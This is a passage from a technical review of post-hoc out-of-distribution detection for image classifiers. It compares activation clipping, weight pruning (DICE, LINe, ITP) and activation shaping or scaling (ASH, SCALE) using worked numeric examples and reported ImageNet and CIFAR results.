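Another prediction was that training on more classes would produce more useful features. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise 10 raised its AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. This is weaker evidence because the extra classes also added much more training data, which could help for other reasons.

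Two experiments in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) also fit the hypothesis. With a network trained on handwritten digits, noise was easier to detect than characters from other alphabets. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, cropped images were easier to detect than resized ones. The paper's explanation is that cropping breaks up an object's overall structure. The argument is partly circular, though, because nobody measured how familiar the features were separately from how easy the images were to detect.

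Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that the absence of familiar features is only part of what distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs. A class normally gives small weights to the features it doesn't use, which nearly removes them from its logit. But a large enough activation can still contribute noticeably. With a weight of 0.05, an activation of 2 adds only 0.1 to the logit, but an activation of 60 adds 3. This suggests another reason clipping could help, since a ceiling of 2 would bring the contribution back to 0.1.

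Their own detector compares an input with typical examples of its predicted class, using the activations both before and after multiplication by the class's weights. In their example, which uses one ImageNet class and the Hiera-H network, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the most confidently misclassified unfamiliar ones, about 9% lower. The detector's average scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

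Rabinowitz and colleagues also reviewed earlier findings about the size of the activation vector. One successful method, PostMax, relies on OOD inputs having larger vectors, but several other papers found that their vectors are smaller. In some networks, certain known classes have larger vectors than OOD inputs and others have smaller ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern. If they are right, we can't argue in general that clipping takes more from OOD inputs.

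Clipping might still help when novel images have weaker activations on average, because the errors that matter come from the novel images with high scores. In the blurring experiment, Dietterich and Guyer found that the novel images with the highest maximum logits activated object-related units more strongly than the average familiar image did. Clipping limits how much each of these units can contribute. In the constructed example with c = 2, no unit can add more than 2 to the logit for class A, so a logit of 5.25 requires at least three active units. The score then depends more on how many familiar features are present and less on how strong any one of them is.

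## What does removing weights do?

Clipping an activation changes what that unit contributes to every class. DICE, short for "directed sparsification", instead removes individual final-layer weights, each of which links one unit to one class. It keeps only the weights that add most to the logits on familiar data.

Sun and Li started from a plot of each unit's contribution (its activation times its weight) to the "airplane" logit of a CIFAR-10 network. On airplane images, only some of the units contributed much. On photographs of house numbers, many other units contributed as well, by amounts that varied widely from image to image. Sun and Li regard these erratic contributions as noise and delete the links that carry them:

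1. Run the training images through the network. For every unit j and class c, average the contribution w_cj h_j over all the images.
2. Rank these averages in a single list covering all units and classes, and find the k largest.
3. Keep the k corresponding weights and set all the others to zero.
4. Score ID images with the reduced layer, and set the threshold λ from those scores.

For a new input, the logits are

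f′ = (M ⊙ W)h + b

where M has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight dropped, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The detector then computes the energy score from f′. The setting p is the share of weights dropped. At p = 0.7, the ImageNet ResNet-50 keeps 614,400 of its 2,048,000 final-layer weights, or about 614 per class. That is only an average, because the single ranking lets some classes keep far more weights than others.

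A weight has the same value for every image, so its average contribution is the weight times the unit's mean activation. Sun and colleagues had found that these means are nearly constant across units when a ResNet-50 processes ImageNet images. To the extent that this holds, DICE ranks weights by their signed value, keeping large positive ones and dropping small and negative ones.

### Removing a link in the example

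The constructed ID input, (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5), can stand in for the average over ID data. With k = 4, DICE keeps half of the eight weights.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to class A | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average contribution to class B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Weights for class A after DICE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights for class B after DICE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

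Three of the four dropped weights were already zero, so the only change is the loss of the weight from unit 4 to class A. That weight added 0.5 to the ID input's logit for A and 4.5 to the OOD input's. Without it, the ID input's logit for A falls from 5.25 to 4.75, and its energy score falls from 5.27 to 4.79. The OOD input's logit for A falls from 5.25 to 0.75, below its logit of 1.5 for B, and its energy score falls from 5.27 to 1.89.

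DICE and clipping fail on different inputs. A ceiling of 2 lowered the score of the second ID input from the clipping example, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), to 2.81. DICE leaves it at 5.26, because units 1 and 2 keep their links to class A. But the OOD input (4.5, 0, 1.5, 0) also keeps its full score of 5.27 under DICE, while the ceiling would reduce it to 3.00. DICE removes links that are unimportant on average, regardless of the size of the activation that passes through them.

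### The original results

Sun and Li tested DICE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-101, which had 342 penultimate units, and on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They chose p using random-noise images as stand-in OOD data, settling on 0.9 for both CIFAR networks and 0.7 for ImageNet. The OOD test sets were the same as in the ReAct experiments. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Training data and OOD set | Energy | ReAct | DICE |
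|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of six sets | 26.55 | 26.45 | 20.83 |
| CIFAR-100, average of six sets | 68.45 | 62.27 | 49.72 |
| ImageNet, iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 25.63 |
| ImageNet, SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 35.15 |
| ImageNet, Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 46.49 |
| ImageNet, Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 31.72 |
| ImageNet, average of four sets | 58.41 | 31.43 | 34.75 |

DICE cut the energy score's false acceptances by 41% on ImageNet and 27% on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC rose from 86.17% to 90.77% on ImageNet and from 81.19% to 87.23% on CIFAR-100. ReAct had a lower average FPR95 than DICE on ImageNet, but DICE did much better on Textures, where clipping had helped least.

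The CIFAR averages hide large differences between OOD sets. With the CIFAR-100 network and LSUN-Crop, DICE lowered FPR95 from 14.72% to 0.93%, while clipping raised it to 25.55%. On Places365, DICE made almost no difference with the CIFAR-100 network and made detection worse with the CIFAR-10 network, raising FPR95 from 39.40% to 48.59%.

### The choice of weights

Sun and Li compared five pruning rules on ImageNet, each with p = 0.7, to test whether any kind of pruning would work. All figures are percentages.

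| What the rule removes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
| Random units | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Weights with the smallest absolute values | 52.81 | 87.08 |
| Units with the smallest weight vectors | 90.80 | 49.15 |
| Weights with the lowest average contribution (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |

Three of the five rules made detection worse than removing nothing, and pruning whole units by the size of their weights made it no better than guessing. Magnitude pruning, the usual way to shrink a network, helped slightly. It differs from DICE mainly by keeping large negative weights, which DICE removes. Sun and Li attribute the 18-point difference in FPR95 to these weights.

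A CIFAR-100 experiment gives similar evidence. Keeping the weights from both ends of the ranking gave an average FPR95 of 59.93%, compared with 49.72% for the top end alone and 99.70% for the bottom end alone. However, the 59.93% is probably not independent evidence, because it is identical to the paper's figure for magnitude pruning. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figures are also identical.

The effect of p also suggests that negative weights matter most. On ImageNet, removing the lowest-ranked tenth of the weights reduced FPR95 from 58.41% to 40.25%, more than three-quarters of the gain at p = 0.7. FPR95 stayed between 34.5% and 35% from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7 and rose to 75.79% at p = 0.99. The penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 can't be negative, so the lowest average contributions must come from negative weights, if there are enough of them. On this network, DICE therefore probably gains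 more from removing strongly negative contributions than from removing many tiny ones.

Such links are unimportant only in the sense that they don't raise a class's logit. A large negative weight can lower a logit considerably, so removing it raises the logit. The reduced layer still classifies nearly as well as the full layer, with an ImageNet accuracy of 73.82% at p = 0.7 compared with 75.20%.

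### Does lower variance explain the gain?

Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on the variance of the logits. On OOD inputs, let v_j be the contribution of unit j to one class's logit, and let σ_j² be its variance. If the contributions are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum of the σ_j². Removing a set of units from the sum therefore lowers the variance by

Σ σ_j², summed over the removed units

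For instance, if four contributions have variances of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the logit has a variance of 12 and a standard deviation of 3.46. Removing the last contribution reduces the variance to 3 and the standard deviation to 1.73. With less spread, fewer OOD inputs should reach a high logit by chance.

This result is correct, but it holds for any set of removed units. Random removal at p = 0.7 removes 70% of the summed variance on average, and it made detection worse. Lower variance doesn't improve detection by itself. Halving every logit cuts the variance by three-quarters, but a detector that scores inputs by their largest logit would still rank them in the same order.

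Detection depends on the gap between the average ID and OOD scores relative to the spread of the scores. If a random share q of the contributions to a logit survives, the gap shrinks on average to q times its old size, but the standard deviation shrinks only to about √q times its old size. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation therefore also falls to about √q times its old value. With q = 0.3, the gap is 30% of its old size, and the standard deviation and the ratio are each about 55% of theirs. Random removal should therefore make detection worse, as it did.

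In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023) removed various percentages of the weights at random from an ImageNet ResNet-50 and reported the best result. FPR95 fell from 59.26% to 49.42% on SUN and from 64.92% to 54.40% on Places. Picking the best of several settings favours random removal, but that alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of about ten points on both datasets, so the simple model with independent contributions must leave something out.

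Unlike random removal, DICE preserves the gap. Sun and Li measured the average largest logit on CIFAR-100 images and subtracted the average for the six OOD sets:

| Share of weights dropped | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between ID and OOD averages | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Even with 90% of the weights removed, the gap is larger than it was with all of them. Part of the explanation depends on how the weights are ranked. Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, argue that the links with the lowest average contributions on ID data will generally contribute more on OOD data, so removing them reduces OOD logits more than ID logits. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about sensitivity, their own measure of importance. They found that the weights they pruned for low sensitivity had an average sensitivity of 0.00018 on ID data and 0.00024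 on OOD data.

Some of this difference comes from selection. If we pick the links that contribute least on one collection of images, they will tend to contribute more on almost any other collection, including one of only familiar dogs. So the ranking can help even if it captures nothing specific to unfamiliar classes. For the same reason, DICE might lower the scores of familiar images more when those images come from a narrow range of classes.

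Sun and Li say that reducing the variance of each logit widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. This doesn't follow for a single logit, because its mean and variance can change separately, but it is more plausible for the largest of many logits. If an OOD input's 1,000 logits were independent draws from one bell curve, the largest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the centre on average. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1 would lower the largest logit by about 3.2 on average. An ID input's largest logit usually belongs to the correct class and is high for systematic reasons, so reducing the noise should lower it less.

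### Correlated contributions

The contributions of real units are not fully independent, so a logit's variance includes twice the covariance of each pair of contributions. Removing a unit also removes its covariances with the other units. These can be negative, so pruning can increase the logit's variance. For example, suppose two units always have equal activations, and their weights for a class are 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, but if DICE drops the negative weight, the logit varies with the remaining unit. DICE drops negative weights first, which makes this case relevant.

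Sun and Li checked the correlations for the airplane logit of their CIFAR-10 network, using house numbers as the OOD data. Most of the covariances were close to zero, but there were enough of them that the terms among the kept units added up to 2.2. The variances of the removed units plus all the covariance terms came to 6.8, so DICE lowered the variance of this logit by 4.6. This check covered only one class and one OOD set, and the result may differ for others.

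### Measuring importance class by class

DICE averages a link's contribution over training images of every class, which can undervalue links from specialised units. For example, a unit might have an activation of 5 on images of one ImageNet class and 0 on all others. Its mean activation over a balanced training set would be 0.005. If its weight for that class is 1, DICE would score the link at 0.005, even though the link adds 5 to the correct logit on every image of that class.

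Ahn, Park and Kim (2023), in *LINe*, average over each class separately. They base their measure on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages the effect of removing a player over all possible combinations of players. With thousands of units, there are far too many combinations to try, so they approximate the value of unit j as

|h_j × ∂f/∂h_j|

The second factor is the rate at which the network's output changes with the activation. If the output is the logit for a class, that rate is the unit's weight, and the measure is the absolute value of DICE's contribution. An approximation that needs more computation selected the same top units and gave the same detection results.

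LINe finds the input's predicted class, then applies two masks prepared for that class, one removing the least important units and the other removing the least important weights. It then clips the remaining activations. Ahn and colleagues give the motivation that ID images activate more units than OOD images do. Clipping fits this motivation because capping activations makes the score depend more on the number of active units.

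On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, LINe reached an average FPR95 of 20.70%, compared with 34.75% for DICE. But LINe also clips activations, and without clipping its FPR95 was 44.88%, so the difference doesn't show that class-specific importance is the better measure. LINe removed only 10% of the units and 10% of the weights in this experiment, but even when DICE dropped just 10% of the weights, its FPR95 was 40.25%, still better than LINe without clipping. Adding class-specific pruning to clipping did help a lot, lowering FPR95 from 35.40% with clipping alone to 26.88% with the unit mask or 23.19% with the weight mask.

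LINe shares one of DICE's weaknesses. With the CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the average FPR95 from the energy score's 68.45% to 35.67% but raised FPR95 on Places365 from 79.20% to 88.50%.

### Measuring sensitivity instead of contribution

Chen and colleagues ask how much the energy score would change if a weight changed slightly. Their sensitivity for a weight is the absolute value of this rate of change, averaged over the training images. For the final layer, it has a simple form:

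sensitivity of w_cj = average of P(c) × h_j

Here P(c) is the softmax probability of class c, and the activations are rectified. A weight is therefore sensitive if its unit is active on images that the classifier assigns to the weight's class. Unlike DICE's measure, the formula doesn't multiply by the weight, so a negative weight can be as sensitive as a positive one.

They define a unit's sensitivity as the average over its weights. Since the class probabilities for each image add up to 1, this equals the unit's mean activation divided by the number of classes. So pruning the least sensitive units removes the ones least active on in-distribution data.

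In the constructed example, with the ID input again serving as the average, unit 4 is the least sensitive unit. Removing it gives the same scores as DICE, 4.79 and 1.89. With the four least sensitive weights removed instead, the two inputs still have identical scores. The ID input has a probability of only 2.3% for class B, so all four weights for B rank below the link from unit 4 to class A, and that link remains. Including images of class B in the average would change the ranking, but the example shows that the two measures can select different links to cut.

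Chen and colleagues prune both the least and the most sensitive weights. They argue that the least sensitive weights are redundant, and that removing the most sensitive ones makes the network's output change less sharply, which other researchers have linked to better generalisation. They report that removing the least sensitive 40% of weights lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.07 points, while removing the most sensitive 1% lowered it by 4.53. Even so, removing just the most sensitive 0.5% improved detection considerably.

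With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, pruning only weights gave an average FPR95 of 34.00%, almost the same as DICE. Pruning only units gave 29.12%, and pruning both gave 25.93%. However, Chen and colleagues chose their pruning percentages using 50,000 real OOD images from a larger version of ImageNet, while Sun and Li tuned DICE using only random noise. The better results may be partly due to the better tuning data.

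Their explanation also conflicts with one of their own observations. They argue that pruning insensitive weights lowers the logits of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs, but their plots show that the scores of both groups rose after pruning at both ends. Their formula uses the absolute value of each weight, so every removal counts as a reduction, even though removing a negative weight raises the logit. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

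### Pruning for each input

A weight that matters on ID data can still contribute far too much on an OOD input. This happens in the constructed case (4.5, 0, 1.5, 0), which DICE leaves at its full score. Xu and Yang found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where an important weight for "airplane" sometimes made abnormally large contributions on OOD images.

Their method, ITP, prunes in two stages. It first removes the weights with the lowest average contributions, much as DICE does, but computes each average only from images of the weight's own class. For each new input, it then also removes any weight whose contribution is unusually high for that class:

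(contribution − class mean) / class standard deviation > λ

In this formula, λ is a cut-off for contributions, separate from the detector's threshold. Xu and Yang describe this as pruning parameters, in contrast to methods that edit activations. But a positive weight cancels out of the ratio, which then tests whether the activation is unusually high for the class. The second stage therefore resembles clipping with a separate limit for every unit and class, except that it deletes an excessive contribution instead of capping it.

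Deletion is harsher than capping. Suppose the link from unit 1 to class A contributes 2 on average for images of that class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cut-off is 3 standard deviations. A contribution of 4.5 is five standard deviations above the mean, so ITP removes the link. The score of the OOD input (4.5, 0, 1.5, 0) drops from 5.27 to 1.89. The unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), loses the same link, and its score drops from 5.26 to 1.14, below the OOD input's.

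## How can deleting most activations help?

DICE and ITP decide what to remove using averages over the training data. ASH, short for "activation shaping", uses only the input itself. It ranks the input's activations against one another and deletes the lower ones, up to 90% or more of them. Djurisic and colleagues describe three versions, which differ only in the last step:

1. Find the p-th percentile of this input's activations, t.
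2. Set every activation below t to zero.
3. Treat the remaining activations in one of three ways. ASH-P (pruning) leaves them alone. ASH-B (binarizing) sets each of them to s/n, where s is the sum of all the activations before pruning and n is the number that remain. ASH-S (scaling) multiplies each of them by exp(r), where r is s divided by the sum of those that remain.

The detector then computes the energy score as usual. With a ResNet-50 and p = 90, it keeps about 205 of the 2,048 activations for each image. The shaping requires no training data, but setting the threshold λ still requires ID images.

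The factor r increases with the share of an input's total activation that ASH deletes. If the top tenth of the units holds the whole total, r is 1 and ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by 2.72. If the top tenth holds 40% of it, r is 2.5 and the multiplier is 12.18. ASH-S therefore scales an input's remaining activations up more when pruning removes a larger share of the total.

### The example with the lower half removed

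With p = 50, two of the four activations survive in each of the constructed inputs.

| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) |
| Activations after ASH-P | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) |
| Activations after ASH-B | (3, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 3) |
| Activations after ASH-S | (8.96, 8.96, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4.08, 12.23) |
| Original energy score | 5.27 | 5.27 |
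| Energy score after ASH-P | 4.02 | 5.27 |
| Energy score after ASH-B | 6.00 | 4.70 |
| Energy score after ASH-S | 17.93 | 14.27 |

Pruning alone puts the two inputs in the wrong order. The lower half of the OOD input's activations was already zero, so it loses nothing, while the ID input loses a third of its total activation. ASH-B restores that third by spreading the original total of 6 evenly over the two remaining units. For the OOD input, this also moves activation from unit 4 to unit 3, which has a smaller weight for class A. ASH-S multiplies the ID input's remaining activations by exp(6/4) = 4.48 and the OOD input's by exp(6/6) = 2.72, which reverses the order.

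Multiplying by r instead of exp(r) would restore the original total exactly, and the scores would be 6.00 and 5.27. Djurisic and colleagues tried this linear version on ImageNet with p = 90. Its average FPR95 was 36.72%, compared with 22.80% for the exponential version. Because r is at least 1 for rectified activations, the exponential always increases the relative differences in r. For inputs with r = 2.5 and r = 2.2, the linear multipliers differ by 14% and the exponential ones by 35%.

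ASH-B depends on using the sum of the activations from before pruning. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* summarises the method with a slightly different formula, which sets each remaining activation to the mean of the remaining activations. This formula doesn't compensate for what pruning removed. In the example, the ID input would score 4.02 and the OOD input 4.70, so the OOD input would again wrongly score higher.

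In the clipping example, a ceiling of 2 pushed the score of the unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), below the OOD input's. ASH-B gives the picture 5.26, above the OOD input's 4.70. ASH-S gives both inputs 14.27, because the lower half of each one's activations is all zeros, so r is 1 for both.

ASH-P and ASH-S nearly always predict the same class, because multiplying every remaining activation by one positive number preserves the order of the logits, apart from the effect of the constants b. Scaling does change the softmax output, though Djurisic and colleagues say it doesn't. The top probability of the ID input is 98.2% after ASH-P and almost exactly 100% after ASH-S.

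### The original ImageNet results

Djurisic and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same four OOD sets as the ReAct experiment. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with average AUROC in the last row.

| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P, p = 60 | ASH-B, p = 65 | ASH-S, p = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 44.57 | 14.21 | 11.49 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 52.88 | 22.08 | 27.98 |
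| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 61.79 | 33.45 | 39.78 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 42.06 | 21.17 | 11.93 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 50.32 | 22.73 | 22.80 |
| Average AUROC | 86.17 | 92.95 | 89.04 | 95.06 | 95.12 |

ASH-P removed 14% of the energy score's false acceptances, and the other two versions removed 61%. So pruning alone helped a little on real images. It didn't help in the constructed example because that OOD image has no activation in its lower ranks to remove, but real OOD images usually have some.

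ASH-B and ASH-S have almost the same average FPR95 but do well on different sets. ASH-S was better than ASH-B on iNaturalist and much better on Textures, but worse than ReAct on SUN and Places. ASH-B beat ReAct on all four sets, though by only 0.4 points on Places. The comparison also depends on the percentile, since ASH-B's average rises to 27.58% with p = 90, the setting used for ASH-S.

The Textures figure for ASH-S may be too good. ASH-S accepts only 11.93% of the images, but about a quarter of the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked showed something from an ImageNet class. If that share holds for the whole set, ASH-S must reject more than half of the images that show ImageNet classes.

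With DenseNet-101 networks, ASH-S also had the lowest average FPR95 of the three versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Places365, however, it raised the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 from 39.40% to 48.45%, almost the same increase as with DICE.

### Which units survive

ASH-B discards most of the information in the activations. Every remaining activation has the same value, s/n, so the logit for class c is

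f_c = s × (average of class c's weights over the remaining units) + b_c

In the example, the weights for class A average 1 over units 1 and 2 and 0.75 over units 3 and 4. Multiplying these averages by the total activation of 6 gives logits of 6 and 4.5. The score depends on the input's total activation and on which units are in its top group, but not on how the activation is divided among them.

Discarding the relative sizes of the remaining activations seems to help. ASH-B and the linear version of ASH-S keep the same units and the same total, and differ only in that ASH-B makes the remaining activations equal. At p = 90 on ImageNet, the linear version had an average FPR95 of 36.72% and ASH-B had 27.58%. This fits the reasoning behind ReAct, because ASH-B also reduces very large activations, replacing the OOD input's 4.5 with 3. Clipping high activations and deleting low ones are therefore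 less opposed than they seem, at least for this version of ASH.

Djurisic and colleagues also tested ASH-RAND, which replaces each remaining activation with a random number between 0 and 10. On ImageNet with p = 65, its average FPR95 was 45.37% and its AUROC was 90.80%. Both figures are better than those of the plain energy score, which uses the true activations. The network still classified 72.16% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.13% normally. These results suggest that much of the information about an input's class, and about whether the input is familiar, lies in which units are most active.

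If the random numbers are drawn uniformly from the range, they average 5. The expected logit is then 5 times the sum of the class's weights over the remaining units, plus b_c. For class A in the example, this gives 10 for the ID input and 7.5 for the OOD input, so the order is correct. But with only two units left, the noise would reverse the order in about a third of draws. In a ResNet-50 with p = 65, about 717 units remain, so much more of the noise averages out.

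ASH-RAND still did much worse than ASH-B, which has an FPR95 of 22.73% with the same units. The random values add noise and erase the input's total activation, which ASH-B keeps, and either or both could explain the gap. Giving every remaining unit the same fixed value for all inputs would remove the noise without restoring the total, which would show how much each effect contributes.

The advantage over the energy score also disappears when fewer units remain. At p = 90, ASH-RAND had an FPR95 of 59.35%, slightly worse than the energy score and nearly three points worse than ODIN's 56.48%. The paper's claim that ASH-RAND consistently beats these baselines is true only for AUROC. The rows for p = 70 and p = 75 have identical detection figures but different accuracies, so one of them is probably a copying error.

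*Ranked Activation Shift* provides a similar test without the noise. It sorts each input's activations and replaces the largest with the average largest activation of ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every input then has the same set of values, and only their assignment to units differs. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a newer collection of OOD sets, this lowered average FPR95 from 50.46% to 40.92%. The order of the units was therefore enough for a 9.5-point reduction, though ASH-S did better, reaching 35.05% on the same sets. This method uses the whole ranking, while ASH-RAND uses only which units are in the top group.

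*AdaSCALE* (2025) provides another kind of evidence that the top group differs between ID and OOD inputs. It slightly altered the pixels that had little influence on a ResNet-50's prediction, then compared the activations before and after. The largest activations changed more for OOD images than for ID images, and *AdaSCALE* concludes that the positions of high activations are less stable in OOD images. However, the paper plots changes in activation values, and a larger change makes a unit more likely to leave the top group but doesn't guarantee it. If the conclusion is right, the set of top units is fairly reliable for an ID image and partly accidental for an OOD image.

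### One threshold per input

ASH could set its cut-off from pooled training data, as ReAct does with its ceiling, and delete every activation below the 90th percentile of that pool. Djurisic and colleagues compared this global threshold with the usual per-input one on the ImageNet ResNet-50. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Version | FPR95, per-input | FPR95, global | AUROC, per-input | AUROC, global |
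|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S, p = 90 | 22.80 | 54.74 | 95.12 | 87.75 |
| ASH-B, p = 90 | 27.58 | 48.25 | 94.24 | 89.39 |

With a global threshold, ASH-S is only slightly better than the energy score alone. A global threshold leaves some images with many active units and others with few, whereas a per-input threshold leaves every image with the same number.

The constructed example shows how this can make ID and OOD inputs harder to separate. If the ID input stands in for the training data, the global median is 1.75. The ID input still keeps units 1 and 2, but the OOD input now keeps only unit 4. ASH-B assigns the total of 6 to that unit, so both inputs score 6.00. Under ASH-S, the OOD input's score rises from 14.27 to 17.07, just below the ID input's 17.93.

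Inputs with weak activations can gain even more. For example, an OOD input with activations (0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.8) keeps two units under its own threshold and has an ASH-S score of 12.30. Under the global threshold, it keeps only the last unit, r rises from 1.66 to 2.67, and the score becomes 25.91, well above the ID input's. Dietterich and Guyer found fewer high activations in images of new classes, so this problem could be common.

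It can't be the whole explanation, however. Raising a global threshold leaves fewer units, which should make the problem worse, yet ASH-S with a global threshold improved from an FPR95 of 54.74% at p = 90 to 44.24% at p = 99. Djurisic and colleagues also say that the per-input threshold always works better at the same percentile, but in their own results at p = 99, ASH-B did better with the global threshold (41.70%) than with the per-input one (45.43%).

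### Are the deleted features redundant?

Djurisic and colleagues suggest that a large network produces more features than classification requires. The extra features may help it adapt to other tasks, but they make it worse at telling seen data from unseen data, and pruning removes them. They call this a conjecture and propose testing whether simplified features also help in areas such as transfer learning, where a network trained for one task is reused for another.

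The accuracy results support the first half of this idea. With 90% of its activations deleted, the ResNet-50 still classified 74.98% of ImageNet images correctly, so most of an image's activations are nearly unnecessary for choosing its class. But this redundancy doesn't explain why deleting activations should lower the scores of OOD images relative to ID images. If cleaning were the main benefit, ASH-P, which does nothing else, should have produced most of the gain, but it produced less than a quarter of it at the setting Djurisic and colleagues reported.

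"Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection" also describes ASH-P as a modified ReLU whose cut-off is raised from zero to t, which depends on the input. This is accurate, and the paper uses it to recommend more research on activation functions that adapt to the input. But the description doesn't explain why the change improves detection, and it leaves out the adjustments that make ASH-B and ASH-S much stronger than ASH-P. The paper also plots energy scores for ImageNet and iNaturalist images. The two sets of scores overlap less as ASH-S prunes more, but the plots don't show why.

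Djurisic and colleagues end their paper with a public request for explanations. On the project page, they list why ASH works among the questions they haven't sufficiently answered, and they offer redundancy only as a "possible explanation". They invited researchers with better answers to collaborate on later versions of the paper.

*Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024), which shares two authors with the ASH paper, gives a more specific account. It argues that the largest activations matter most because OOD images tend to produce abnormally high ones, as ReAct's experiments showed, and because a network can classify well using only its highest activations, as ASH's showed. These observations are reasons to examine the largest activations, but they don't determine what a detector should do with them. The first observation would equally justify clipping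 them. The paper's own method deletes no activations. It keeps the comparison between an input's total activation and the sum of its largest activations, and multiplies the logits by the square of that ratio.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proposed an explanation in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*. They argue that ASH-S succeeds because of the multiplication, and that deleting activations makes detection worse.

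## Does pruning or scaling do the work?

ASH-S deletes an input's lower activations and multiplies the rest by exp(r). Xu and colleagues propose a method, SCALE, that keeps the multiplication and leaves out the deletion. It computes r as ASH-S does, then multiplies every activation by exp(r), including those below the percentile. The detector computes the energy score from the new logits:

f′ = exp(r)Wh + b

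The percentile p is now used only to calculate r. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues use p = 85, so r is an image's total activation divided by the sum of its largest 307 or so activations out of 2,048.

SCALE multiplies every activation by the same factor but leaves the constants b unchanged, so a class that leads only because of its constant could lose its lead. The SCALE paper concludes from the shared factor that the predicted class can never change, which is strictly true only without those constants. Such changes must be very rare, since the ResNet-50 classified 76.18% of ImageNet images correctly both with and without SCALE.

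With p = 50, the constructed inputs give these scores:

| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) |
| r | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Multiplier exp(r) | 4.48 | 2.72 |
| Activations after SCALE | (8.96, 8.96, 6.72, 2.24) | (0, 0, 4.08, 12.23) |
| Energy score, pruning only (ASH-P) | 4.02 | 5.27 |
| Energy score, pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 17.93 | 14.27 |
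| Energy score, scaling only (SCALE) | 23.53 | 14.27 |

The ID input's score is 65% higher than the OOD input's under SCALE and 26% higher under ASH-S. Pruning lowers the ID input's score by 5.60 points but does not lower the OOD input's.

The two inputs separate only because their multipliers differ. Temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a classifier's confidence, scales every input's logits by the same constant, so it would have left the two inputs tied.

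### Why clipping and scaling can both help

ReAct and ASH both improve detection, although ReAct reduces the largest activations and ASH keeps only the largest. The factor r explains most of this apparent contradiction. ASH-S deletes the lower activations but uses their sum to compute r, so they still affect the score.

At p = 85, r ranges from 1, when the top activations make up the entire total, to about 6.7, when all the activations are nearly equal. An input whose activity is concentrated in a few large activations therefore gains little from scaling. It also tends to lose a lot to clipping, which cuts the largest activations. In the example, a ceiling of 2 removes 2.5 from the OOD input's total of 6 and nothing from the ID input.

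If clipping and scaling respond to the same pattern, using both should add little. Djurisic and colleagues found that adding ReAct's clipping to ASH-S slightly worsened its average FPR95 on ImageNet, from 22.80% to 24.88%.

The two methods also share a weakness. The unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), has an r of 1 and a SCALE score of 14.27, the same as the OOD input's. Clipping had scored it just below the OOD input.

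But clipping, unlike r, depends on the absolute size of the activations, so it penalises strong activations even when many units have them. Doubling the ID input's activations to (4, 4, 3, 1) leaves r at 1.5, yet the ceiling now removes 5 from a total of 12. This is 42%, the same share that it removes from the OOD input.

### Deriving the difference in r

Xu and colleagues model ID activations as a rectified Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ, as Sun and colleagues did, to explain why r should be larger for familiar inputs. They also use a rectified Gaussian for OOD activations, without the skew.

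Let γ = μ/σ. Xu and colleagues assume that γ is higher for ID inputs, arguing that a well-trained network responds more strongly to inputs like its training data. Their proposition is that, if so, the top activations hold a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, for some range of percentiles. That makes r larger for ID inputs.

The formula for r follows in three steps, with p written as a fraction:

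1. The average activation after the ReLU is σ(γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), where φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left.
2. Let z be the point on the standard bell curve with an area of p to its left. The activations above the percentile average σ(γ + C), where C = φ(z)/(1 − p).
3. Those activations come from a share 1 − p of the units. Dividing the total by their sum gives

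r = (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)) / ((1 − p)(γ + C))

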